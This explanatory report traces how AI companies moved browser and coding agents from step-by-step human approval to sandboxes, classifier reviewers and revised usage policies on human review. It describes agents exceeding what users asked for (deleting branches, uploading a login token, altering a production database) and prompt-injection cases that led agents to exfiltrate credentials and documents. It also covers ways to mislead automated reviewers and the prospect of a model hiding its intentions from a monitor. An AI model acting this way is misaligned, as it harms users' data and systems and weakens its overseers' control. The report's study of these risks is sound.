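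That duty is vague. OpenAI's 2023 policy had required a qualified person to review tailored legal and financial advice, but "human involvement" could mean that the landlord studies every application or that he glances at the agent's ranking and picks the first name. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse high-stakes decisions based on highly sensitive personal data, and it refused in all ten manual tests. Unlike a developer in 2021, the landlord does not have to describe any safeguards, but OpenAI has built some into the product.

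The guidelines do not require users to read confirmation prompts carefully or to check the agent's work afterwards. OpenAI introduced the guidelines as "tips" on complying with its policies, although much of the text describes prohibitions. Users must follow any line that repeats the usage policy, because that policy already binds them. It is less clear whether a line that appears only in the guidelines, as the one on share trading may, is binding.

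On 11 March 2025, OpenAI offered Operator's model to selected API customers. They could change the model's instructions and connect it to a whole computer instead of a browser, and OpenAI said both increased the risk. The model had completed 38.1 percent of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, more than twice Claude's score of the previous October but too few for reliable work. OpenAI gave these customers its checks for prompt injection and sensitive sites, along with software for running the agent in isolation. As with function calling, it recommended human oversight but did not require it.

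OpenAI published a sample prompt from its OSWorld tests that gave the model full authority to act and continued, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation". That is reasonable in a benchmark, where nothing real is at stake and nobody is there to answer. A company automating its invoices overnight might also want to dispense with oversight because nobody would be there to answer, but real money would be involved.

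### Why the companies launched when they did

Anthropic argued that releasing computer use early would help safety because it could begin dealing with problems "before the stakes are too high". It expected future models to be more dangerous and thought computer use might make those dangers worse. Its model at the time needed only the second level of safeguards on its own scale.

This argument is sensible if the lessons carry over to stronger models, and the work on prompt injection suggests that some did. But it does not establish how widely to release the feature, because a few hundred testers might have taught Anthropic much of what a public beta did. The company also saw computer use mainly as a new way for the model to apply existing skills, so it expected ordinary harms such as spam and fraud more than catastrophes.

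OpenAI likewise said it wanted to learn from a small group first, because its outside testers might have missed the worst problems. The testers, from twenty countries, had to avoid causing real harm and sometimes worked with mock websites and emails. OpenAI planned to extend Operator to more subscribers once it was confident that the product was safe and usable at scale. Six months later it gave more subscribers these capabilities through ChatGPT agent, while acknowledging that the risk had increased. It also expected to keep adjusting "the amount of oversight required from the user" to make the agent more useful.

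Neither company mentioned competitors as a reason, but the timing suggests they may have been one. Anthropic launched in October 2024, Google and Microsoft released or previewed agents before the end of the year, and OpenAI followed in January. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) described the companies as "racing", though it found the demonstrations unimpressive because people could already do all those tasks easily. Willison's *Introducing Operator* (2025) noted that Operator's interface closely resembled Anthropic's October demonstration.

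Shavit and colleagues had predicted this kind of competitive pressure, but the launch dates don't show how strong it was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that agents would work in 2025, so a January launch fitted the company's announced plans. The technology had also just become good enough to demonstrate. Before Operator's model, the best OSWorld result that OpenAI cited was 22.0 percent. That improvement alone might have led several companies to launch within months of each other, although rivalry probably made it harder for them to wait for better defences against prompt injection.

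When OpenAI released a much stronger computer-using model in September 2026, Fortune (2026) credited Anthropic with pioneering the field but said computer-using AI was still not mainstream. OpenAI began selling Dots, its always-on personal agents, the same month.

Critics thought the companies had moved too soon with a technology that had a known security flaw. Willison was nervous that Operator stayed signed in to websites by default, since users could delete the stored logins but would easily forget to. The Decoder raised the deeper problem that language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from text planted by an attacker, a weakness known since at least GPT-3. On that view, no amount of patching makes it safe to give a browser agent control of its user's accounts.

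The companies conceded much of this. In late 2025, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" while announcing that it was making its browser extension available to more users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the agent in its web browser was an attractive target. The company had trained another AI system to search for successful attacks so that it could fix weaknesses before criminals found them. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody has fully solved either.

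The Decoder rejected the comparison between prompt injection and scams, because scams exploit human inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits the way language models work. That difference is real, but it matters less than the critics supposed, because an agent could be useful despite some successful attacks, just as a bank can operate despite fraud if fraud is rare and it can limit the losses. This argument was weak in early 2025, when Operator's finished model failed 23 percent of OpenAI's injection scenarios. It was much stronger by mid-2026, when Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's browser tests.

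In the meantime, users were responsible for part of the defence. In December 2025, OpenAI advised them to keep the agent signed out of their accounts where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and give narrow instructions. It warned them against asking an agent to review their emails and "take whatever action is needed".

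## 2025 and 2026: coding agents and the end of step-by-step approval

A browser agent that confirms purchases may interrupt its user once or twice per errand, but a coding agent, which writes and tests software, can take hundreds of actions on a single task. Anthropic's Claude Code at first asked the user to approve most of them. By November 2026, it normally started in a mode where a second AI model approves or blocks actions instead of the user. OpenAI offered a similar mode in its coding agent Codex, which shares its name with the company's 2021 code-writing model.

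Neither company's usage policy had required the approval prompts, which were a product feature, so both companies could replace them by changing a setting.

### Why the agents asked first

A coding agent works in the same kind of loop as the travel app that booked a hotel room, but its tools read and edit files and run shell commands on the programmer's computer. A shell command is an instruction to the operating system that can run a program, delete a folder or contact a server.

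These commands let the agent do nearly anything the programmer could do at the same keyboard. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code could therefore read files freely at launch but needed approval to change them, run commands or use the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were programmers, who could read a command and judge what it would do.

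Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates the company's concerns with examples from its own incident log. Claude deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared server because it misinterpreted an instruction. It also uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a production database, which live services depend on. Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeager" because the model was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

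### From asking every time to running unattended

Claude Code has six permission modes. The table follows Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and the newer *Permission modes*.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and simple file commands in the project folder | Claude Code asks the user |
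| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the classifier approves | The user must approve a plan before Claude edits anything |
| Auto | Reading, and editing in the project folder | The classifier approves or blocks most of them |
| Don't ask | Reading, and actions the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few still need approval, such as deleting the user's home folder |

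Anthropic recommends the bypass mode only inside an isolated environment, and users must accept responsibility for the agent's actions before using it. Even in this mode, a command to delete the home folder normally brings up a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code blocks the command if nobody answers. Users can turn off this prompt with a setting whose name includes "even more dangerously skip permissions".

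Codex has separate settings for two things that Claude Code's modes combine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what the agent can reach, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. In the usual configuration, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but needs approval to use the network or change files elsewhere. Users can make it read-only or remove both the sandbox and the approvals. They can also send approval requests to a reviewer agent, although in mid-2026 requests still went to the user by default.

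Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in stages. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the product on 12 November, lists auto as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Scripted runs without a user present still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

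### One bug fix in two modes

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery, and a programmer asks Claude Code to fix it.

In Manual mode, Claude reads the checkout code without asking. It needs approval to add a test that reproduces the fault, to install a software package the test needs, and to run the test. It asks again before it edits the checkout code and before it reruns the test. It also asks before it records the change in the project's history, uploads it to the shared repository, and opens a pull request, which proposes the change to colleagues. That makes eight prompts if the first attempt works. The programmer can reject a bad edit before Claude makes it, but has to stay at the keyboard.

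In auto mode, Claude can complete the same fix without asking the programmer for approval. It edits the project's files without any check, because the programmer can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier checks the test runs and the installation. Its default rules allow installing packages that the project already lists, uploading to the project's own repository, and opening a pull request that matches the task. The programmer might not look at anything until the pull request is ready.

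The modes differ more when something goes wrong. Suppose the test fails because a database contains old orders, and Claude decides to delete them. In Manual mode, the programmer sees the command and may notice that it names the live database. In auto mode, the classifier should block the command because Claude did not create the data and the programmer did not mention deleting it. Claude then receives the reason for the block and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer. In bypass mode, the deletion would run unchecked.

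The classifier should also stop Claude from merging a pull request that no person has approved, or installing the new version on the shop's live servers. Anthropic's earlier description of auto mode listed uploading changes directly to a project's main branch as an action to block, but its current documentation allows this. Unless the shop has protected that branch, a change could enter the main version of the code before any colleague has read it.

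### How carefully people read the prompts

Anthropic later admitted that within weeks of Claude Code's launch, users had begun approving requests without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. The company first reported that users approved 93 percent of requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 percent.

An approval rate that high proves little on its own, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Better evidence is that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, so the same people were evidently willing to say no when asked about the whole approach.

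Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 percent refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

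The testers had no code to protect, and some may have realised that nothing in a test environment could hurt them. Programmers working on their own company's systems probably do better than 13.6 percent, but the decline over a session is harder to explain this way. Anthropic also published the result while making auto mode the default.

A smaller experiment was more favourable to human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action themselves blocked about six percentage points more of those seven than an automated reviewer did, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group, who set rules in advance, blocked the fewest, 20 points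 below those who decided on each action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved many of the unwanted actions when asked.

These results are compatible if people's attention depends on how many prompts they see and how often they should refuse one. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, and should have refused more than a third of them. A programmer may see hundreds and find nothing wrong with any of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer who tires, finds that asking for approval of every action can be less safe than asking for approval of fewer.

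Approval prompts can also be hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever that script contains.

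### What experienced users do instead

Many users had stopped using approval prompts before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which has neither approval prompts nor a classifier.

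Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which would put them on the loop instead of in it. The company concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

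The interruption figures support only part of that. The most common reason for interrupting Claude, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions helped people steer the work, but the figures don't measure how many harmful actions they stopped. Frequent approval also doesn't necessarily mean growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

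Anthropic was less confident three months later, in its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude. It wrote that watching an agent works only if the user is technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course. That becomes harder as the commands get more ambitious and when several agents work at once.

### Sandboxes and lists of allowed commands

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do even if no one judges its actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code in October. The operating system lets commands write only inside the project folder and denies them network access by default. Because most commands can run safely within those limits, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent.

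A sandbox works regardless of why an agent misbehaves. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's instructions had no mismatch to flag, because the instructions came from the user. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the outgoing request would have stopped the theft.

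But a sandbox does not protect what is inside it. An agent can still delete the project it is working on or write bad code. People also have to let the agent connect to the internet for some tasks, and those connections can allow more than they intend. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, needs access to the company's servers to work, so its sandbox allowed that connection. A malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload the user's documents to those servers with an attacker's access key. Because the address was approved, the sandbox let the documents through to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any key but the session's own.

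A list of allowed commands is even simpler. The programmer decides once that the agent may run certain commands, such as the project's tests, and the agent stops asking. But people write these lists to get rid of prompts, and they can allow too much. In June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule, and many of the rules allowed any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing anything. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, including one employee whose list let Codex start another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

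Even a narrow rule approves a command only by name. An agent that may run the tests without asking and may also edit the test files can therefore change what the approved command does. While auto mode is on, it ignores the broadest rules but keeps narrow ones, such as the one for running tests.

### A second model as the reviewer

The classifier in auto mode has to distinguish actions the user authorised from actions that merely seem related to the task. It first runs a fast yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the model evaluates it again and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

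Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It withholds the agent's explanations and the contents of web pages and files, so the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and a prompt injection on a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier may lack facts it needs. If Claude tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether Claude looked up that ID or invented it.

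Codex's reviewer judges only requests to leave the sandbox and certain other actions that need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, compared with 720 stops if a user had to approve each action manually.

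In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or steal data. The team also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands and warned users not to treat it as a guarantee.

Independent researchers got much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on jobs such as deleting old files and cancelling computing tasks. The automatic reviewers approved between 54 percent (Claude Code) and 93 percent (Codex) of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help.

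Missing limits in the requests explain most of this. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the rule against the action. When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests, the reviewers approved only 8 to 26 percent of those actions. When the agents repeated the complete tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions.

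It is a little unfair to mark a reviewer wrong for breaking a rule nobody gave it, but people often leave out such limits, and Anthropic designed auto mode with that in mind. One of Anthropic's examples of an action to block is an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the most similar name. A careful agent would ask whose files the user meant, but auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. For now, a user can gain more by adding one sentence about what the agent may touch than by choosing a better reviewer.

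### What the error rates mean for 1,000 actions

In Anthropic's tests, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7 percent of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

Suppose the classifier judges 1,000 actions, ten of them overeager. It would wrongly block about four of the 990 harmless actions, which would do little harm because Claude usually finds another way. It would stop about eight of the ten overeager actions and miss one or two. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent, which would mean missing one to three of the ten.

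People who caught bad actions at the same rate as Anthropic's paid testers would miss eight or nine out of ten. Claude Code's classifier would miss five or six out of ten if the user's requests were as incomplete as those in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Overeager actions are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. If one action in a thousand were overeager, the classifier would let one through in roughly every 5,900 actions. That may be acceptable for one programmer with good backups, but a company whose agents take 10,000 such actions a day would have one or two failures daily. Most might be trivial, but the failure rate does not measure how bad the worst one would be. For that reason, Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, though auto mode does not enforce this.

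Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manually approved sessions may have involved riskier tasks.

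### Logs and the finished change

Logs let people reconstruct what an agent did. Codex can record its user's requests, the approval decisions and the results of each action, but this is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, when security software at the company reports that Codex did something unusual, another AI agent reads the log to work out what the user had asked for and what happened.

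A log of an agent's actions cannot undo them, and it may not even show that something went wrong. Anthropic points out that after a prompt injection has caused an agent to send data somewhere, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

The last safeguard is to review the finished change. Programmers reviewed each other's code long before coding agents existed, and the practice suits software unusually well because a reviewer can see exactly which lines changed, run the tests and restore the old version. OpenAI advises Codex users to work on a separate branch, save often and review the agent's code as they would a colleague's.

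Reading the code does not reveal what else the agent did while writing it. The delivery fix could be correct even if Claude had deleted a colleague's test data to produce it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise these agents, therefore recommends that teams treat code review and action approval as separate checks.

### Capability and commerce

Agents can now do tasks so long that it is impractical for a person to approve each command. METR, the successor to the team that tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication, tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that time horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to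 as much as 27 hours, or about three days' work, on a new set of harder tasks, and were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Agents' ability to do longer tasks is a reason to want fewer approval prompts, but it does not show that fewer prompts are safe. A model that can finish a 27-hour task still fails half the time. Anthropic observes that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around a restriction. Capability also cannot fully explain the move away from step-by-step approval, because users were already tired of the prompts when agents could do only much shorter tasks.

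The commercial reasons are clearer than they were for browser agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said that under the old default, users could not start a large task and walk away. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to ask permission for a routine web request. Business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 percent more pull requests, according to Anthropic, though the keenest users may have adopted it first. AI companies also sell more model usage when agents work through the night.

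The providers are among the heaviest users of coding agents. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing a securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Keeping the old approval prompts would have slowed Anthropic's own work considerably.

### Too much to review

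Those figures also support the main objection to reviewing agents' work afterwards, that people cannot read everything agents produce. If checking one engineer's daily code took ten minutes in 2024, checking 45 times as much at the same pace would take seven and a half hours. A reviewer with that workload will probably start to skim pull requests, out of the same approval fatigue that permission prompts caused.

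Defenders of automatic approval reply that constant prompts never produced careful review, and the evidence largely supports them. People approved nearly everything, grew less attentive as a session went on, and often bypassed the prompts, which left them with no protection. A classifier that misses 17 percent of overeager actions is a clear improvement for those users, though Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command.

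But the reply does not answer the objection about volume. A classifier can stop Claude from deleting a database, but it does not check whether the delivery charge is now correct. A person still has to check that, and the time saved on prompts helps only if people spend some of it reviewing the plan and the finished change. Users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests they can do this when the questions are few and worth answering.

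Automated reviewers will have to handle much of the rest, and they may lose their current advantage. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which their reviewer does not check. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

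## 2024 to 2026: which decisions and actions still need a person

Anthropic and OpenAI could drop approval prompts from their coding agents because no usage policy required them. But since 2024 at the latest, both companies have required human involvement in many decisions about people's jobs, homes, health and money. Both have kept this requirement but changed which uses it covers, and Anthropic has also specified what the reviewer must do.

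### OpenAI moves from decisions to actions

In January 2024, OpenAI banned API developers from making "high-stakes automated decisions" but did not specify how much human involvement was enough. A developer could presumably comply by having a person make the final decision.

In October 2025, OpenAI reworded the clause to prohibit automating high-stakes decisions "without human review" in thirteen areas, including insurance, medicine and migration. The company had also merged its rules for different products, so the clause applied to ordinary ChatGPT users as well as developers.

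The current clause, in force since 20 November 2026, covers "high-stakes actions". OpenAI defines these to include decisions, transactions, submissions and anything else an agent does that materially affects someone's rights, safety, "other consequential interests" or access to essential services. The words "such as" now introduce the list of areas, so an action can be high-stakes in an area OpenAI did not name.

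An immigration adviser might have an AI agent fill in and submit a client's visa application. Under the 2025 wording, the adviser could argue that the agent decided nothing, since the immigration office grants or refuses the visa. But a wrong date on the form could still lead the office to refuse it. The new wording covers the submission itself, so a person has to review it.

The clause does not specify who must review an action. If an agent is about to file its user's tax return, the user's answer to a confirmation prompt might count as human review, even if the user knows nothing about tax. An ordinary purchase probably requires no review under this clause because it does not materially affect anyone's interests, but a large enough payment might require it.

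OpenAI has a separate rule for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice. In 2025 it prohibited such advice without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The 2026 version keeps that condition but applies it to people who build or offer AI tools that advise others. The rule therefore doesn't cover someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash, but it probably covers a company that sells a dermatology chatbot. The company also must not suggest that the chatbot holds a medical licence.

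### Anthropic's three versions

In June 2024, Anthropic set out separate rules for high-risk uses because these uses posed an elevated risk of harm, according to its *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*. The rules covered seven areas: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and media content that a system generates and publishes automatically.

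In these areas, Anthropic required a "qualified professional in that field" to review advice and decisions before the customer released or finalised them. This review was compulsory only for content that went to consumers or the general public and for decisions about an individual, and Anthropic strongly encouraged it in other cases. Customers also had to disclose that they were using AI.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the high-risk requirements were for consumer-facing outputs, "not for business to business interactions". This probably narrowed the review requirement less than it seemed to, because the 2024 text already exempted much of the advice companies give each other. The September 2025 clause, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, still required a professional to review "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals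 or consumers". The disclosure rule changed more clearly, since companies now had to disclose their use of AI only if they presented the model's output directly to individuals or consumers.

The announcement and the clause could lead to different conclusions. For example, a software firm might sell employers a tool that ranks job applicants. Someone who read only the announcement might think the tool was exempt, because the firm deals only with businesses and the applicants never see the ranking. But the ranking directly affects the applicants, so someone who read the clause would expect a human reviewer.

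Under the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, Anthropic applies the requirements to anyone who uses its products to make a "High-risk AI Recommendation", with no exception for business customers. The term includes ranking job candidates. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Anthropic's position that the duties have not changed, and adds that customers and a company's own lawyers can now hold a product team to the explicit wording.

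The same revision also removed automated publishing from the high-risk list, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. A news website can therefore publish articles written by Claude without having a professional check them, as long as it does not mislead its readers. AI21 and Cohere once required a person to approve automated posts to the public, and Anthropic has now dropped its own similar rule. Instead, it added more specific bans on deception, such as one against running a network of supposedly independent websites that confirm each other's claims in order to influence search engines and AI systems.

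### What Anthropic requires now

The eleven high-risk areas are more precise than the seven from 2024, which covered any "integration related to" a subject such as legal guidance. The table gives examples from each.

| Area | Recommendations that need review |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on a specific legal matter, or preparing documents for them to file |
| Medical | Diagnosing a condition, or changing a dose |
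| Finance | Recommending particular investments to someone, or preparing their tax return |
| Credit | Approving or refusing a loan, or producing a credit score for that purpose |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy, or deciding a claim |
| Housing | Ranking rental applications, or starting an eviction |
| Employment | Ranking candidates, setting pay or shifts, or dismissing a worker |
| Education and credentials | Admitting students, or grading an exam that determines graduation |
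| Healthcare access | Setting someone's place on a waiting list |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding who is eligible for a benefit, or how much they receive |
| Legal status and adjudication | Deciding an asylum application or an arbitration |

A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each recommendation before the customer delivers it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. To be qualified, the reviewer needs enough training or experience in the field to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. An experienced recruiter can usually review a ranking of candidates without a formal certificate, but only a suitably licensed clinician can review a treatment plan where the law reserves that work for clinicians.

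The reviewer must also have the authority to change the recommendation. A call-centre employee who can only read the model's decision to a customer does not satisfy the rule. The qualified person remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the advice or decision.

The customer must clearly tell anyone who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision that AI helped produce it, but need not name Claude or Anthropic. This goes further than the 2025 rule, because an employer must tell a rejected job applicant about the AI's role even if it never showed them the model's output.

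Anthropic does not require human review for work that is related to these areas but does not produce the recommendation itself. Claude can explain how eviction law works without a lawyer's review, but a company that uses it to tell a tenant whether to withhold next month's rent needs a lawyer to review that advice. The exemption also covers wellness content on subjects such as sleep or exercise, explanations of a diagnosis a doctor has given, and tasks that carry out a person's decision or apply a fixed formula that leaves the model no judgement about the individual.

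The exclusion for internal research, drafting and summaries could weaken the rule. An employer is not allowed to let Claude reject applicants without review, but it can ask Claude to summarize 300 applications. If the summary of a strong application leaves out the most relevant job, the employer may review the summary in good faith and still reject the applicant. The policy does not explicitly require the reviewer to consult the original documents.

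It is also unclear how the rule applies to people who ask Claude about their own affairs. Under a literal reading, someone who asks for advice on their own symptoms receives a high-risk recommendation that no doctor has reviewed. Anthropic probably did not mean to forbid this, since the stated aim is to protect individuals from advice others give them and decisions others make about them. OpenAI's 2026 wording on licensed advice avoids the problem by referring to tools that advise "others".

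Anthropic waives human review for four kinds of decision if they are wholly favourable to the individual and the law permits it: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting access to a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit or service. The waiver does not cover loans, jobs or homes. That is sensible, because a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it, and offering one applicant a job or flat usually means rejecting the others.

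### One insurance claim under both policies

Suppose a burst pipe ruins a kitchen floor and the owner claims €4,000. The insurer's AI system examines the photographs, the repair estimate and the policy, then recommends what to pay. The table compares what the two companies require for the system to carry out its own recommendation.

| Outcome | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in full | No review, if the law permits | Human review, if the payment materially affects the owner |
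| Paid in part | Review by a qualified person with authority to change the amount | Human review |
| Denied | Review by a qualified person with authority to reverse the denial | Human review |

OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between favourable and unfavourable actions. A payment is a transaction, insurance is one of the listed areas, and €4,000 matters to most households. Read literally, the clause therefore requires someone to review even a full payment. Anthropic's exception is easier to justify, because if the system pays a claim it should have refused, the insurer bears the loss and can decide how many such mistakes to accept.

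Anthropic is stricter about the other two outcomes. It requires the reviewer to understand claims and the owner to be told that AI was involved. OpenAI's clause requires neither. For a full payment, Anthropic waives only the review, so the owner should apparently still be told.

Some payments are hard to classify. If the policy has a €250 excess, the part of any loss that the owner always bears, the insurer owes €3,750 on a €4,000 loss. Anthropic treats a "reduced amount" as less than wholly favourable but does not mention excesses. If a fixed formula subtracts the €250 and the model cannot change the deduction, the insurer could reasonably argue that it has paid the claim in full.

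The waiver also gives insurers a small incentive to be generous. Cutting a €200 claim to €180 would require a claims handler's time, which may cost more than the €20 saved. But owners whose claims the system would reduce or deny will wait longer than those paid immediately, and may need the money just as badly.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, as revised in December 2024, prohibits automated decisions with a material detrimental effect on individual rights, in areas such as insurance, employment and healthcare, unless a human supervises them. A full payment harms nobody's rights, so it needs no supervisor, much as under Anthropic's policy. For denials, "supervision" could mean that an employee watches them go out and intervenes occasionally, which would put the employee on the loop instead of in it. Cohere's early rule against letting outputs influence decisions without a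 human in the loop would have required a person for all three outcomes.

### Machines that could injure someone

The 2026 policy also has a rule for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval. The rule covers vehicles and robots that move among people, machinery that can strike or crush someone, and equipment that controls dangerous energy or materials. It also covers devices that act on the body, safety systems such as fire alarms, and industrial processes whose faults could injure workers or the public.

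If Claude directs a robot arm that moves boxes in a warehouse, nobody has to approve each movement, but a qualified person must be able to observe the arm and stop it at any time. The arm must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. For a drone, which would fall if its motors stopped, a safe state might mean hovering or landing.

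The arm itself, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce any limits on speed, force and reach. If someone labels a box with instructions to move faster, and Claude follows this prompt injection, the arm still cannot exceed its speed limit. Like the sandbox around a coding agent, these limits work even if nobody notices the problem. They matter because the policy requires someone able to observe the arm but does not clearly require constant watching, and even an attentive person may react too late.

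The rule does not apply if a qualified person reviews Claude's plan or commands before the machine carries them out. A factory can therefore have a person review each job beforehand, or it can let the machine run without this review and meet the conditions for stopping it. Anthropic also exempts equipment that only monitors, laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments, and household devices whose failure would cause discomfort or inconvenience at worst.

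### Rules for agents

When Anthropic revised its usage policy in August 2025, it also published guidance called *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which mostly applies existing bans to software agents. Customers may not use agents to track people online without notice or consent, imitate legitimate websites, manipulate polls, send mass abuse reports about other users, or spam crisis helplines. Anthropic said the guidance supplements the policy, which takes precedence.

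None of the examples requires an agent to ask its user before it acts. The guidance forbids unauthorised, illegal or fraudulent financial transactions, but an agent can make a lawful, authorised purchase without asking the user to confirm it. Anthropic instead holds users responsible for what their agents do, so, as Cornelißen explains, a customer cannot excuse a violation by saying the agent acted on its own.

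The two companies' rules differ most on ordinary transactions. Suppose an agent transfers its user's savings to the wrong account. Anthropic's high-risk list includes investment advice and lending decisions but not bank transfers, so its policy does not require anyone to review the transfer. OpenAI's clause covers transactions in "financial activities" that materially affect a person, so someone should review it, even if only the user. OpenAI's policy covers more agent actions, but Anthropic's gives much clearer instructions for the judgements it covers.

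### Uses that human review does not make acceptable

Some uses remain forbidden even with human review. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits individualised or segmented campaign messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", so a campaign may not use OpenAI's models to write different versions of an email for parents, pensioners and students. Campaigns also may not use the models to decide which voter should receive which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public.

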